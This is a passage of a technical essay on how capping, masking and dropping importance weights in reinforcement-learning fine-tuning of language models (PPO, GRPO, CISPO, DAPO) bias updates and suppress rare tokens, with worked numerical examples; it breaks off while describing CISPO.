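# What is lost when fine-tuning drops or clips low-value examples

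## Rewards, advantages and importance weights in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and adjust it toward the responses they want. One common form, reinforcement learning, makes responses with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. Because scores are noisy and the calculations can become unstable, developers have added safeguards, such as discarding training examples that score below expectation or limiting how much a single example can count once the model has moved away from whatever produced it. These safeguards make training steadier, but they also systematically change what the model learns from.

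*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) combined dropping and clipping on about 143,000 conversations with an AI assistant. Each conversation had two candidate responses and a human label for the better one. The method used only the better responses, scored them with a separate model, discarded the third or so that scored below expectation, and clipped the importance weights of the rest to a fixed range around 1. The resulting models did well when people rated them for helpfulness and safety. But the method discarded some 47,000 responses that a person had preferred to an alternative. Perhaps most of these were carelessly labelled or poorly written. They may also have included a good many responses to unusual requests, or choices by raters whose taste differs from the majority's. A high average score for the finished model is compatible with either possibility, and the first step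 in telling them apart is to work through the arithmetic of a single update.

### The quantities in one update

Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey cat, and one possible response is "Ash". The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It might give "Ash" a probability of 0.03. The *behaviour policy* is the model or process that produced the training responses, and it might give "Ash" a probability of 0.02. A *reward model*, usually built from human comparisons, gives each response to a prompt a numerical reward, say 0.7 for "Ash". For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer can assign the reward instead. The *baseline* is the reward expected for the prompt, say 0.5. The *advantage* is the reward minus the baseline, here 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. The *importance weight* is the policy's probability divided by the behaviour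 policy's, here 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5.

An advantage measures a reward relative to the prompt's baseline. A name with a reward of 0.4 has an advantage of −0.1 on this prompt, where the baseline is 0.5. The same reward would give an advantage of +0.1 on a harder prompt with a baseline of 0.3.

The weighted policy gradient puts these quantities together. For N responses y to prompts x, with weights w and advantages A, the parameters move in the direction

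g = (1/N) Σ w · A · ∇log π(y given x)

where π is the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the last factor as the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. The advantage sets how far to go and which way: a positive one raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it. The weight corrects the proportions. In 1,000 draws from the behaviour policy, "Ash" turns up about 20 times, whereas the current policy would have produced it about 30 times. Counting each of the 20 as 1.5 gives 30. Writing μ for the behaviour policy, the general identity, for any quantity f, is

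Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y) = Σ π(y) · f(y)

so a weighted average over old data estimates what an unweighted average over fresh data would have given. Survey statisticians do much the same when they let one respondent stand for more people than another. The identity has a limit: no weight can bring in a response that the behaviour policy never produces.

With exact importance weights, subtracting the baseline from the reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the terms that a constant baseline adds to the gradient cancel, but only if every response is counted in its proper proportion. Otherwise, some of the baseline's effect remains. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that exact weights remove this remaining effect and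 that limiting the weights on rare tokens brings part of it back.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is the product of its token ratios. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of just 1.01, the response has a weight of about 145. Most methods avoid such large weights by giving each token its own weight, which is already an approximation. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token's weight corrects the probability of choosing that token given the text so far, but not the probability of having generated that text.

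### Why the weights depart from 1

If every response came from the current policy, all weights would equal 1 and nobody would need to limit them. But generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers reuse each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is designed for several passes over the same data, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. The weights equal 1 at the first step, then tend to rise for tokens with positive advantages and fall for tokens with negative ones, so weights and rewards soon become correlated.

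Data can also come from an older model. In asynchronous training, some machines generate responses with a saved copy of the model while others update the current one, so the copy falls out of date between synchronisations. Li and colleagues studied a copy that was scheduled to be renewed only every 64 steps. When people wrote the responses, nobody knows how probable each response was. Developers can instead use probabilities from a model trained to imitate the data, as Baheti and colleagues did, and the weight then measures how far the current model is from the imitation model.

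The least obvious cause is numerical. Large systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses and another, the trainer, to compute gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two assign slightly different probabilities to a token, because the result of finite-precision addition depends on the order of the terms, as *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains. The difference is small on average, but the largest gap can reach 1.0, according to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). At that extreme, one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that, during training of a large reasoning model, the two sets of probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9 and the reward did not grow. Computing the output layer at higher precision raised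 the correlation to about 0.99 and fixed the problem.

Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of a token's weight is exactly the sum of a policy lag (how far the trainer has moved since it last shared its parameters) and a numerical discrepancy (how far the two programs differ on the same parameters). In their short training runs on two small models, the discrepancy stayed roughly constant while the lag grew with every update. A limit on the weights can therefore have little effect early in a run but a considerable effect later.

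### Capping, masking and dropping

The literature uses "clipping" for more than one operation, and the differences decide who loses influence.

Capping lowers a large weight to a limit. With a cap of 2, a token with weight 5 and advantage +0.2 pushes the parameters with a strength of 0.4 instead of 1.0. Masking would give the same token no gradient in that update. Yu and colleagues compare two current rules: truncated importance sampling replaces a weight w with the smaller of w and a cap C, while IcePop keeps w if it falls inside an interval and replaces it with zero otherwise. If both rules have an upper limit of 5, a token with weight 4.9 keeps that weight under either one, but a token with weight 5.1 gets a weight of 5 under truncated importance sampling and 0 under IcePop.

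Dropping removes a whole example from the training data, usually because of its advantage rather than its importance weight. An advantage filter can remove a response with an advantage of −0.1 even if its weight is exactly 1, which no cap or mask would affect. An example filtered out before training begins is gone permanently, whereas a masked token can count again at the next update if its ratio has returned to the permitted range. Dropping an example also removes its tokens from the count by which the loss is divided, while masking may not. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a rule that masks entire responses but keeps their tokens in that count. If this rule masks one of three equally long responses, the other two each keep a one-third share of the loss, whereas dropping that response beforehand would raise their shares to one half.

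### PPO's clipping rule

PPO is the best-known method with a limit on the ratio, and its rule looks like a cap on first reading. Write r for the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated the data. Schulman and colleagues maximise the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip forces r into the stated range and ε is a small number, typically 0.2. With that value the cases work out as follows.

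| Advantage | Ratio r | r · A | clip(r) · A | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | nonzero |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | nonzero |

In the top row, the objective stays at 1.2 whether r is 1.5 or 1.6, so its derivative with respect to the parameters is zero and the token drops out of the update. PPO therefore masks tokens with a positive advantage and a ratio above the limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule explicitly as a multiplier on each token, which equals 0 in the two cases where the objective is flat and 1 everywhere else. In the bottom row, where the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, the token keeps its full weight of 1.5, and if the ratio were 15 it would keep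 a weight of 15.

The rule exists because training without it can fail badly. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of −0.39 with no limit or penalty and 0.82 with ε = 0.2. The networks were tiny by present standards, but developers of language models report the same danger from oversized updates.

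*MiniMax-M1* introduces CISPO, which caps the importance weight and treats it as a fixed multiplier, so that every token keeps some gradient. CISPO's developers call the result "slightly biased". In their test on mathematics problems with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO, a masking method from the PPO family, in half the training steps.

### GRPO's advantage

PPO in its original form estimates the baseline with an additional model, which for language models is about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with an average. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline:

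A = reward of the response − mean reward of all responses to that prompt

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the successful response gets an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If all responses earn the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round. "Group" here means a set of responses to one prompt, not a set of users.

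The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but many later variants don't. This division greatly increases the advantage of rare successes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. If only one of the 64 is correct, its advantage is 0.98 after subtracting the mean and about 7.9 after also dividing by the standard deviation. Omitting the division removes a distortion toward prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that it also weakens the signal from hard prompts that the model almost never solves. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule, so everything in the table above applies to it.

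### Bias, variance and effective sample size

The *bias* of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of single estimates from that average. The *mean squared error*, the average squared distance of single estimates from the true value, equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose one component of the gradient has a true value of 0.20, and exact weights give estimates that average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30. These estimates have no bias and a mean squared error of 0.09. Suppose capped weights give estimates that average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Their mean squared error is 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, about seven times smaller, so the capped weights give the better estimate despite their bias. With a hundred times as much data, both variances shrink a hundredfold but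 the bias doesn't change. The mean squared errors are then 0.0009 for the exact weights and 0.0026 for the capped ones, so the exact weights are better. Something similar happens over a long training run, because random errors in successive updates partly cancel, while a constant bias shifts every update in the same direction.

The *effective sample size* is the usual way to measure how much noise unequal weights add. It equals (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. Ten responses, nine with weight 1 and one with weight 11, have an effective sample size of 20²/130, or about 3.1. Dividing the actual number by the effective one gives the *design effect*, here 3.25. The statistician Leslie Kish developed this measure for surveys, and *The Impact of Typical Survey Weighting Adjustments on the Design Effect* gives his formula in an equivalent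 form, as 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

The effective sample size has some predictive value in fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data from a stale copy, importance weighting kept the model close to one trained on fresh data until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual one. But Spencer (2001), in *An approximate design effect for unequal weighting*, notes that the justification for the formula assumes no correlation between the chance of selection and the quantity of interest. Reused training data violate this assumption because updates raise the weights of responses that earned high rewards. The effective sample size is therefore best read as a warning of noise.

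The effective sample size also doesn't show which response's weight produced the noise. Capping the weight of 11 at 3 raises the effective sample size of the ten responses from 3.1 to 8 and lowers the heavy response's share of the total weight from 55 per cent to 25.

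## The bias and variance of a clipped importance weight

The error that a cap introduces has a simple exact form. Let f be any quantity that training averages over responses, such as the reward, or the advantage times the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely. With exact weights, the average of w · f over data from the behaviour policy μ has the correct expected value under the current policy π. A cap c replaces w with min(w, c), and because

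min(w, c) = w − max(w − c, 0)

the expected value shifts by

bias = −E[ max(w − c, 0) · f ]

where E averages over responses from the behaviour policy. Only responses with weights above the cap contribute to the bias, each in proportion to its excess. Writing the weight as π/μ turns the same expression into −Σ max(π(y) − c · μ(y), 0) · f(y). Training with a cap therefore treats no response as more than c times as probable as it was under the behaviour policy. The excess probability doesn't go to other responses. It disappears, so the weights average less than 1.

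If f is a reward that is never negative, capping can only bias the estimate downward. In a gradient, f can have either sign, so the errors from different responses may add up or cancel.

### A response that has become five times as likely

Suppose a response has probability 0.01 under the behaviour policy and 0.05 under the current policy, so w = 5. This response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, so the true expected reward is 0.05. If the weight is capped at 2, the estimate averages 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 0.02, which is 0.03 too low. The bias formula gives the same result, −0.01 × (5 − 2) × 1 = −0.03.

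In return, the cap makes the estimate much steadier. With exact weights, a single draw yields 5 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.01 × 5² − 0.05² = 0.2475. With the cap, the variance is 0.01 × 2² − 0.02² = 0.0396. Averaging over n draws divides each variance by n but leaves the bias alone, so the mean squared errors are

exact: 0.2475/n
capped: 0.0396/n + 0.03²

These are equal at n = (0.2475 − 0.0396)/0.0009 = 231. The capped estimate is better than the exact one only with fewer than 231 draws.

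With 100 draws, 37 per cent of batches don't contain the response at all, and exact weights give an estimate of 0. In the 26 per cent that contain it at least twice, they give 0.10 or more. The cap lowers 0.10 to 0.04, so batches with too many copies of the response produce smaller errors, and the mean squared error falls from 0.0025 to 0.0013. With 1,000 draws, the estimates vary less between batches, and most of the capped estimate's error comes from the 0.03 that the cap removes. Its mean squared error is then 0.00094, nearly four times that of the exact estimate.

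Masking the response instead of capping its weight would give an estimate of 0 in every batch. This estimate has no variance, but its bias is −0.05, and from 25 draws onward it does worse than the capped estimate. Rescaling the capped weights to average 1 again helps very little, because it spreads the missing probability over all responses instead of returning it to the one whose weight was capped. If no other weight exceeds the cap, the capped weights average 0.97, and dividing by this raises the estimate from 0.02 to about 0.0206. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes training with token weights capped at 2, without this rescaling.

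### How fast the cap should grow

In this example, the cap with the lowest mean squared error for n draws is 5n/(n + 99). It rises with the number of draws, from 2 for 66 draws to about 2.5 for 100 and about 4.5 for 1,000.

Ionides (2008), who introduced truncated importance sampling, proposed capping each weight at √n times the average weight. Since importance weights average about 1, the cap is about 10 for 100 draws and 100 for 10,000. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this keeps the variance finite whenever the average weight is finite, whereas exact weights need a finite average of the squared weight. The rule guards against weights of unknown size but doesn't find the best cap for a particular problem. In the example above, it would leave the weight of 5 untouched from 25 draws onward, although a much lower cap would still help at 100.

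*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) gives a more general condition. The cap c must grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of samples n; then both the bias and the variance go to zero. The best rate depends on how often very large weights occur. If the average of w^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2, and f is bounded, the bias is at most proportional to c^(1−α), and the cap that minimises their error bound grows like n^(1/α). For α = 2 this is √n, as in Ionides's rule. For α = 1.5, where extreme weights are more common, the cap has to grow faster, like n^(2/3).

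Their results also show why people cap weights. With exact weights and α = 2, reducing the chance of an error above a given size from 10 per cent to 1 per cent can take ten times as much data. With a well-chosen cap, less than twice as much is enough, according to their bound.

A constant cap doesn't meet their condition. Economists face a similar problem when they divide by the probability of observing someone and drop people for whom it is very small. In *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, Ma and Wang (2019) say a fixed threshold is difficult to justify unless the researcher accepts that the estimate is of a different quantity. Even the threshold with the lowest mean squared error leaves a bias about as large as the random error, so a conventional confidence interval is centred in the wrong place.

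The right choice of n is less obvious in fine-tuning. Each update uses a batch of roughly constant size, and the correct gradient changes as the model changes, which favors a constant cap. But if the same kind of response exceeds the cap in batch after batch, clipping underweights it each time and the errors add up. A cap that suits one batch can then be too low for the whole run.

### A band around the behaviour policy

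Some methods limit the weight from below as well as above. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, analyse a limit of the form [1 − c, 1 + c], where c is now the distance from 1, so c = 0.2 allows weights from 0.8 to 1.2. Multiplying the limited weight by the behaviour probability gives

μ · clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c) = clip(π, (1 − c)μ, (1 + c)μ)

On average, then, an update weights each token as if its current probability lay between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times its behaviour probability. This can make the weight too large as well as too small. For example, if a token had a behaviour probability of 0.5 and the model now gives it 0.3, training with c = 0.2 counts it as 0.4.

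The band has the same relative width for every token, so its absolute width is tiny for rare ones. With c = 0.2, a token with behaviour probability 0.001 counts as at most 0.0012, even if the current model assigns it 0.01. A token with behaviour probability 0.5 can count as up to 0.6, which is an increase 500 times as large.

A cap only limits how much the rare token contributes to the update, and the token's probability can still move out of the band. PPO's rule comes closer to limiting the probability itself, because a token with a positive advantage gets no further gradient once its ratio passes 1.2. Updates from other tokens may still change its probability. If each batch could raise a token's probability by at most 20 per cent, going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take 35 batches, and the token would have to appear in every one.

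Wu and Xu also show that the bias in the gradient is at most a constant times the total amount by which the current probabilities fall outside the band. This bound shrinks as the band widens and reaches zero once the band contains every weight. They measured the bias for the first token of answers to 500 questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model and artificial advantages. The weights differed from 1 only because the same parameters were run in different programs or number formats.

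With a common inference engine and 16-bit numbers, ignoring the weights gave a bias of 3.1 per cent of the gradient's size, and using weights clipped to 0.8–1.2 reduced it to 0.05 per cent. With parameters rounded to 8 bits, the same clipping only reduced the bias from 11.4 to 5.5 per cent. With a cruder implementation of one of the model's main operations, the bias fell from 28.2 to 18.6 per cent. Clipping to this range therefore leaves almost no bias when nearly all weights already lie inside it, but leaves much of the bias when many lie outside. Wu and Xu didn't measure the additional effect of the model moving away from its data during training.

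### Full weights, capped weights and weights of 1

Setting c = 0 in this band gives every token a weight of 1, which ignores the mismatch. For the response that became five times as likely, the estimate then averages 0.01 instead of 0.05. Its bias is −0.04, the largest of the three choices, but its single-draw variance is only 0.0099. The table shows the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

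| Draws | Full weights | Capped at 2 | Weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.75 | 4.86 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.60 |

Weights of 1 are best up to 42 draws, the cap is best from 43 to 230, and full weights are best from 231 on. The best method depends on how much data there is and how far the policy has moved.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested weights of 1 in actual training. They start from the gradient that PPO's rule gives for a single token:

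(0 or 1) · A · r · ∇log π

The ratio r determines whether the first factor is 0 or 1 (the masking) and also multiplies the gradient (the correction for old data). The variance of the gradient contains the average of r² times other terms, so a few large ratios can make the gradient very noisy. Setting the multiplier to 1 removes r² from the variance but, before any masking, adds a bias of E[(1 − r) · A · ∇log π]. This bias is zero when the data are fresh and grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated them.

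They then removed the correction and the masking one at a time, using a 3-billion-parameter model trained to combine given numbers into a target number by arithmetic. With GRPO and two updates per batch, removing the correction barely affected stability and lowered the reward only marginally over 300 steps. Removing the masking made training unstable. In a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, the final reward was 0.74 with both parts, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without the masking. The variant apparently needed the masking less because its updates were smaller.

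With a single update per batch, every ratio is 1, so there is nothing to correct and PPO's rule never masks anything. GRPO still collapsed in a longer run of 800 steps, so correct weights are evidently not enough to keep training stable. Clipping was useful in these experiments because it kept the model from moving too far at once, but that same limit also holds back rare tokens. Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, and they expect the correction to matter more when the data are older.

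Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested much larger mismatches in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They had an 8-billion-parameter model answer a question, gave it a written critique, and had it answer again. They then trained the model to give the second answer on its first attempt, without the critique. The importance weight is the second answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. On logic puzzles and mathematics problems, setting every weight to 1 gave more stable training and better results than two forms of clipping, and the researchers conclude that variance matters more than bias here. But the bias does unusually little harm in their setting, because a good answer that the model would rarely have found without the critique gets a small exact weight, even though it is the kind of answer they want the model to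 learn.

Capping can also do worse than full weights. Qi and colleagues saw runs collapse earlier with capped token weights than with uncapped ones, and they suspect the cap suppressed useful low-probability tokens. All of these comparisons rely on average scores, so a method could lose some rare but good responses without a visible change in its score.

### Token weights and whole-response weights

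The bias formula holds whether w belongs to a token or to a whole response, but the variance is very different. A response's weight is the product of its token ratios, so small deviations multiply. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, calculate the effect for ratios that vary independently of one another. If each ratio has variance v, the weight of a response with T tokens has variance

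(1 + v)^T − 1

With v = 0.01, a typical ratio is about 10 per cent away from 1. The variance of the weight for a whole response is 1.7 at 100 tokens and about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens. A batch of 1,000 responses with 100 tokens each has an effective sample size of about 370. At 1,000 tokens per response, a handful of responses with very large weights would dominate the update.

Token weights avoid this, but they correspond to a different objective. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that each kind of weight gives an unbiased gradient for its own objective. For whole-response weights, the objective is the reward that the current policy would receive. For token weights, it is an approximation in which the current policy chooses each token after text written by the behaviour policy.

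*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) bounds the gap between the two objectives by 2A(Σ ε)², where A is the largest possible advantage and ε is, for each position in the response, the largest share of probability that the two policies place differently. If ε is 0.001 at every position, the bound is 0.02A for 100 tokens and 2A for 1,000. The bound is therefore of little use for long responses, even when the policies are almost identical at every token.

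An exact weight for a token lies between the two extremes. It is the product of the ratios up to and including that token. Later ratios average 1 and would only add noise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same weight in *EPIC*, and both groups report better results on mathematics problems with it than with clipping whole responses. The derivations assume that a token's advantage depends only on the text so far. GRPO computes the advantage from the reward of the finished response, whose later tokens came from the behaviour policy, so some bias remains in practice.

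Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) moderates the whole-response weight differently, by taking its T-th root. Suppose one token in a 500-token response has a ratio of 5 and all the others have a ratio of 1. A cap of 2 on token weights reduces the influence of that one token, while the same cap on the whole-response weight reduces the influence of all 500. Under GSPO, the response has a weight of only 1.003, so the change in the one token has almost no effect. But if a GSPO weight crosses the limit, the rule can mask the entire response. According to *EPIC*, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use token-level clipping, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip whole responses.

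### Useful directions and fresh data

The best defence of capped weights is that training can use a biased gradient estimate as long as the updates improve the model. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) makes this case for a method that fits one probability distribution to another. Following a capped gradient is still likely to improve the objective, and the bias should fade near the optimum because very few weights should exceed the cap there. Both arguments are heuristic, though the method worked well in the paper's examples.

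The first argument has a geometric basis. If the bias is smaller than the true gradient, the biased update still points partly in the right direction, and a small enough step improves the average objective. The largest bias Wu and Xu measured after clipping was about a quarter of the gradient's size, and it occurred with a narrow band of ±5 per cent.

But an update can improve the average and still move a particular behaviour the wrong way. Suppose raising one parameter makes answers longer. Common responses raise it by 0.03, while a rare response with a weight of 5 lowers it by 0.05, so the correct net change is −0.02. Capping the weight at 2 reduces the rare response's contribution to −0.02, so the net change becomes +0.01 and answers get longer when they should get shorter.

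Fresh data can repair some of this. Suppose a capped update raises a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 when exact weights would have raised it further. If the next batch comes from the updated model, the response is sampled twice as often on average and its weight is back to about 1, so the cap has only delayed the improvement. But this requires the response to be sampled. With eight samples per prompt, a response with probability 0.01 appears at least once in about 8 per cent of batches. If other responses gain probability and push it down to 0.002, this falls to 1.6 per cent. Fresh data also don't remove the numerical differences between the inference engine and the trainer.

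The 2019 argument that the bias fades assumes that the sampling distribution moves toward the target, which doesn't happen with a fixed dataset such as the one Baheti and colleagues used. Each stored response keeps its original behaviour probability, so its weight rises if training makes it more likely. As more weights reach the cap, the bias can grow.

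## Which tokens lose their influence under clipping

PPO measures change by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which can be huge even when the probability barely changes. Qi and colleagues give two examples. If training raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, far above the usual limit of 1.2, and PPO masks the token. If training lowers another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the lower limit of 0.8, so the token keeps its full gradient even though its probability changed about 190 times as much as the first token's.

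The upper limit has no effect on very likely tokens. A probability can't exceed 1, so a token that starts above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2.

Unlikely tokens also reach the limit sooner. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.25 and leaves the others unchanged. A token with probability 0.001 rises to 0.00128, a ratio of 1.28, while a token with probability 0.9 rises to 0.92, a ratio of only 1.02. In practice the gap is wider, because the gradient on a token's own score is proportional to 1 minus its probability. For the same advantage, the gradient is about ten times as large for the unlikely token.

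Numerical differences between the inference engine and the trainer add to this. Qi and colleagues compared the two on identical parameters and found that the probability ratios fluctuated widely for unlikely tokens, while the differences in probability were more stable. If one assigns a token a probability of 0.0010 and the other 0.0013, the ratio is 1.3 before training has changed anything.

Developers limit the ratio to keep the new policy close to the one that generated the data. This closeness is often measured by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. It equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the behaviour policy, so a single token's ratio gives a one-sample estimate of the distance. For the token that rose to 0.001, |r − 1| is 99, but the token is drawn only once in 100,000 times, so it adds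 just 0.00099 to the average. PPO's clipping rule uses the ratio of each sampled token, regardless of how rarely that token is drawn.

Masking can also move a token's probability back toward its old value. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) considers a token above the upper limit whose measured advantage is pure noise, positive and negative equally often. If the ratio is 1.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the contributions of +1.5 and −1.5 cancel without masking. PPO masks the positive one and keeps the negative one, so the average is −0.75, and training lowers the token's probability without evidence against it. Below the lower limit, PPO masks the negative contributions instead, so training raises the token's probability.

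### The tokens that PPO masks

Measurements match this arithmetic. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, reports that the tokens masked at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and found that most masked tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. Many were at positions with high *entropy*, where the model spreads its probability over many possible continuations.

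Low-probability tokens are common enough to matter. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, found that 7.8 per cent of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

*MiniMax-M1* reports that GRPO failed to teach the model long chains of reasoning, and its ablation experiments pointed to clipping as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" often mark a change of direction in an argument, and the base model gave them low probabilities. Their ratios rose so fast that GRPO masked them after the first update on each batch. Each batch had 16 rounds of updates, so these words influenced almost none of the training.

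Qi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In an appendix, they list the 50 tokens masked most often at step 50, with separate lists for responses with positive and negative advantages. "Wait" and "Since" are on both lists, while "Next" and "Instead" are only on the positive list and "However" and "Thus" are only on the negative list. Both lists also include many digits and mathematical symbols. They conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that matter for solving the problems.

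"The" ranks first on one list of the tokens GRPO masked most often and second on the other. The lists don't adjust for how often each token occurred, so common words can rank high simply because they are common. The lists also show that whether a token is unlikely depends on its context, since "the" is the most common word in English but is unlikely to follow "2 + 2 =".

Qi and colleagues cite indirect evidence that the masked tokens matter for learning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics did better on a programming test when it was trained on only the 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy than when it was trained on all of them. This evidence is indirect because entropy belongs to a position and probability to the token chosen there. A model that is 99 per cent sure of the next token will still occasionally produce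 a different one, which is unlikely even though the entropy is low.

### Lifting the limit for unlikely tokens

Qi and colleagues tested the effect directly with their 1.7-billion-parameter model. They removed the ratio limits only for tokens whose behaviour probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the model learned substantially faster than with ordinary GRPO.

They then lifted one limit at a time for the same tokens. Lifting only the upper limit kept the entropy high but hardly made training more efficient, although the usual explanation, that clipping stops unlikely but useful tokens from becoming more likely, suggests it should bring most of the benefit. Lifting only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the reward later dropped as the entropy collapsed and the responses became too uniform. Lifting both limits gave fast and stable learning.

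PPO's lower limit applies to tokens in responses with negative advantages. Without it, updates can keep lowering the probabilities of unlikely tokens in failed answers, which apparently speeds up learning but narrows the range of responses unless other unlikely tokens are free to become more likely. A token masked by the limit has no influence on the update, but masking helps preserve its probability if the update would have lowered it.

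### Training without a limit

Developers might consider removing the limits if they slow learning. Qi and colleagues tried this on 1,460 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve each problem in at least some attempts, so a stable method should eventually reach 100 per cent accuracy. Each training round used 64 problems, with eight responses to each, and made four updates. The researchers chose a 16-bit number format that exposes numerical instability.

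With full token weights and no mask, the trainer and the inference engine diverged until performance collapsed. Capping the weights at 3 in the same test made the collapse happen sooner. Adding the same cap to a method with a PPO-style mask also did harm.

The researchers hypothesize that the cap mostly affects unlikely tokens because their ratios vary most, but they didn't run the obvious check of restoring full weights to those tokens only. In their larger experiments, they capped the weights at 5 by default, even for their own method, which remained stable. So a cap isn't always harmful, though it didn't replace a limit on how far the policy moves.

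Qi and colleagues also looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. Masking tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5, in responses with a negative advantage, was enough. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent it. At most 0.5 per cent of updates were this harmful, and the reward fluctuated more as their share rose. They suggest that heavily penalising a token the model considers likely can damage what the model has already learned, but they didn't test this explanation either.

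A probability can only fall by the threshold of 0.5 if it starts at 0.5 or above, so none of the harmful updates involved an unlikely token. In this test, training was stable with no limit on any increase, and none on decreases for tokens that started below 0.5. PPO's lower limit would also have caught every harmful update, because a fall of at least 0.5 always gives a ratio of 0.5 or less. But a ratio limit also masks many harmless updates.

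The choice of old probabilities for the ratio also matters. Some systems recompute them with the trainer, so the ratio leaves out the numerical gap between the two programs. A PPO-style method that did this collapsed in the same test, and so did Qi and colleagues' own method when they changed it to use recomputed probabilities.

### A higher limit, a capped weight or a different measure

*DAPO* introduced the smallest change, called Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before the rule masks it. If every batch took the token exactly to its limit, its probability would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. DAPO's developers kept the lower limit because they feared that loosening it would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. This fits the collapse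 that Qi and colleagues later saw when they removed only that limit.

Clip-Higher kept the entropy from collapsing. When the developers added it to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the model's score on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38 per cent. All of *DAPO*'s changes together raised the score from 30 to 50 per cent, so Clip-Higher accounted for a small part of the gain.

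CISPO, from *MiniMax-M1*, uses the capped ratio only as a multiplier, so every token keeps a gradient:

min(r, C) · A · ∇log π

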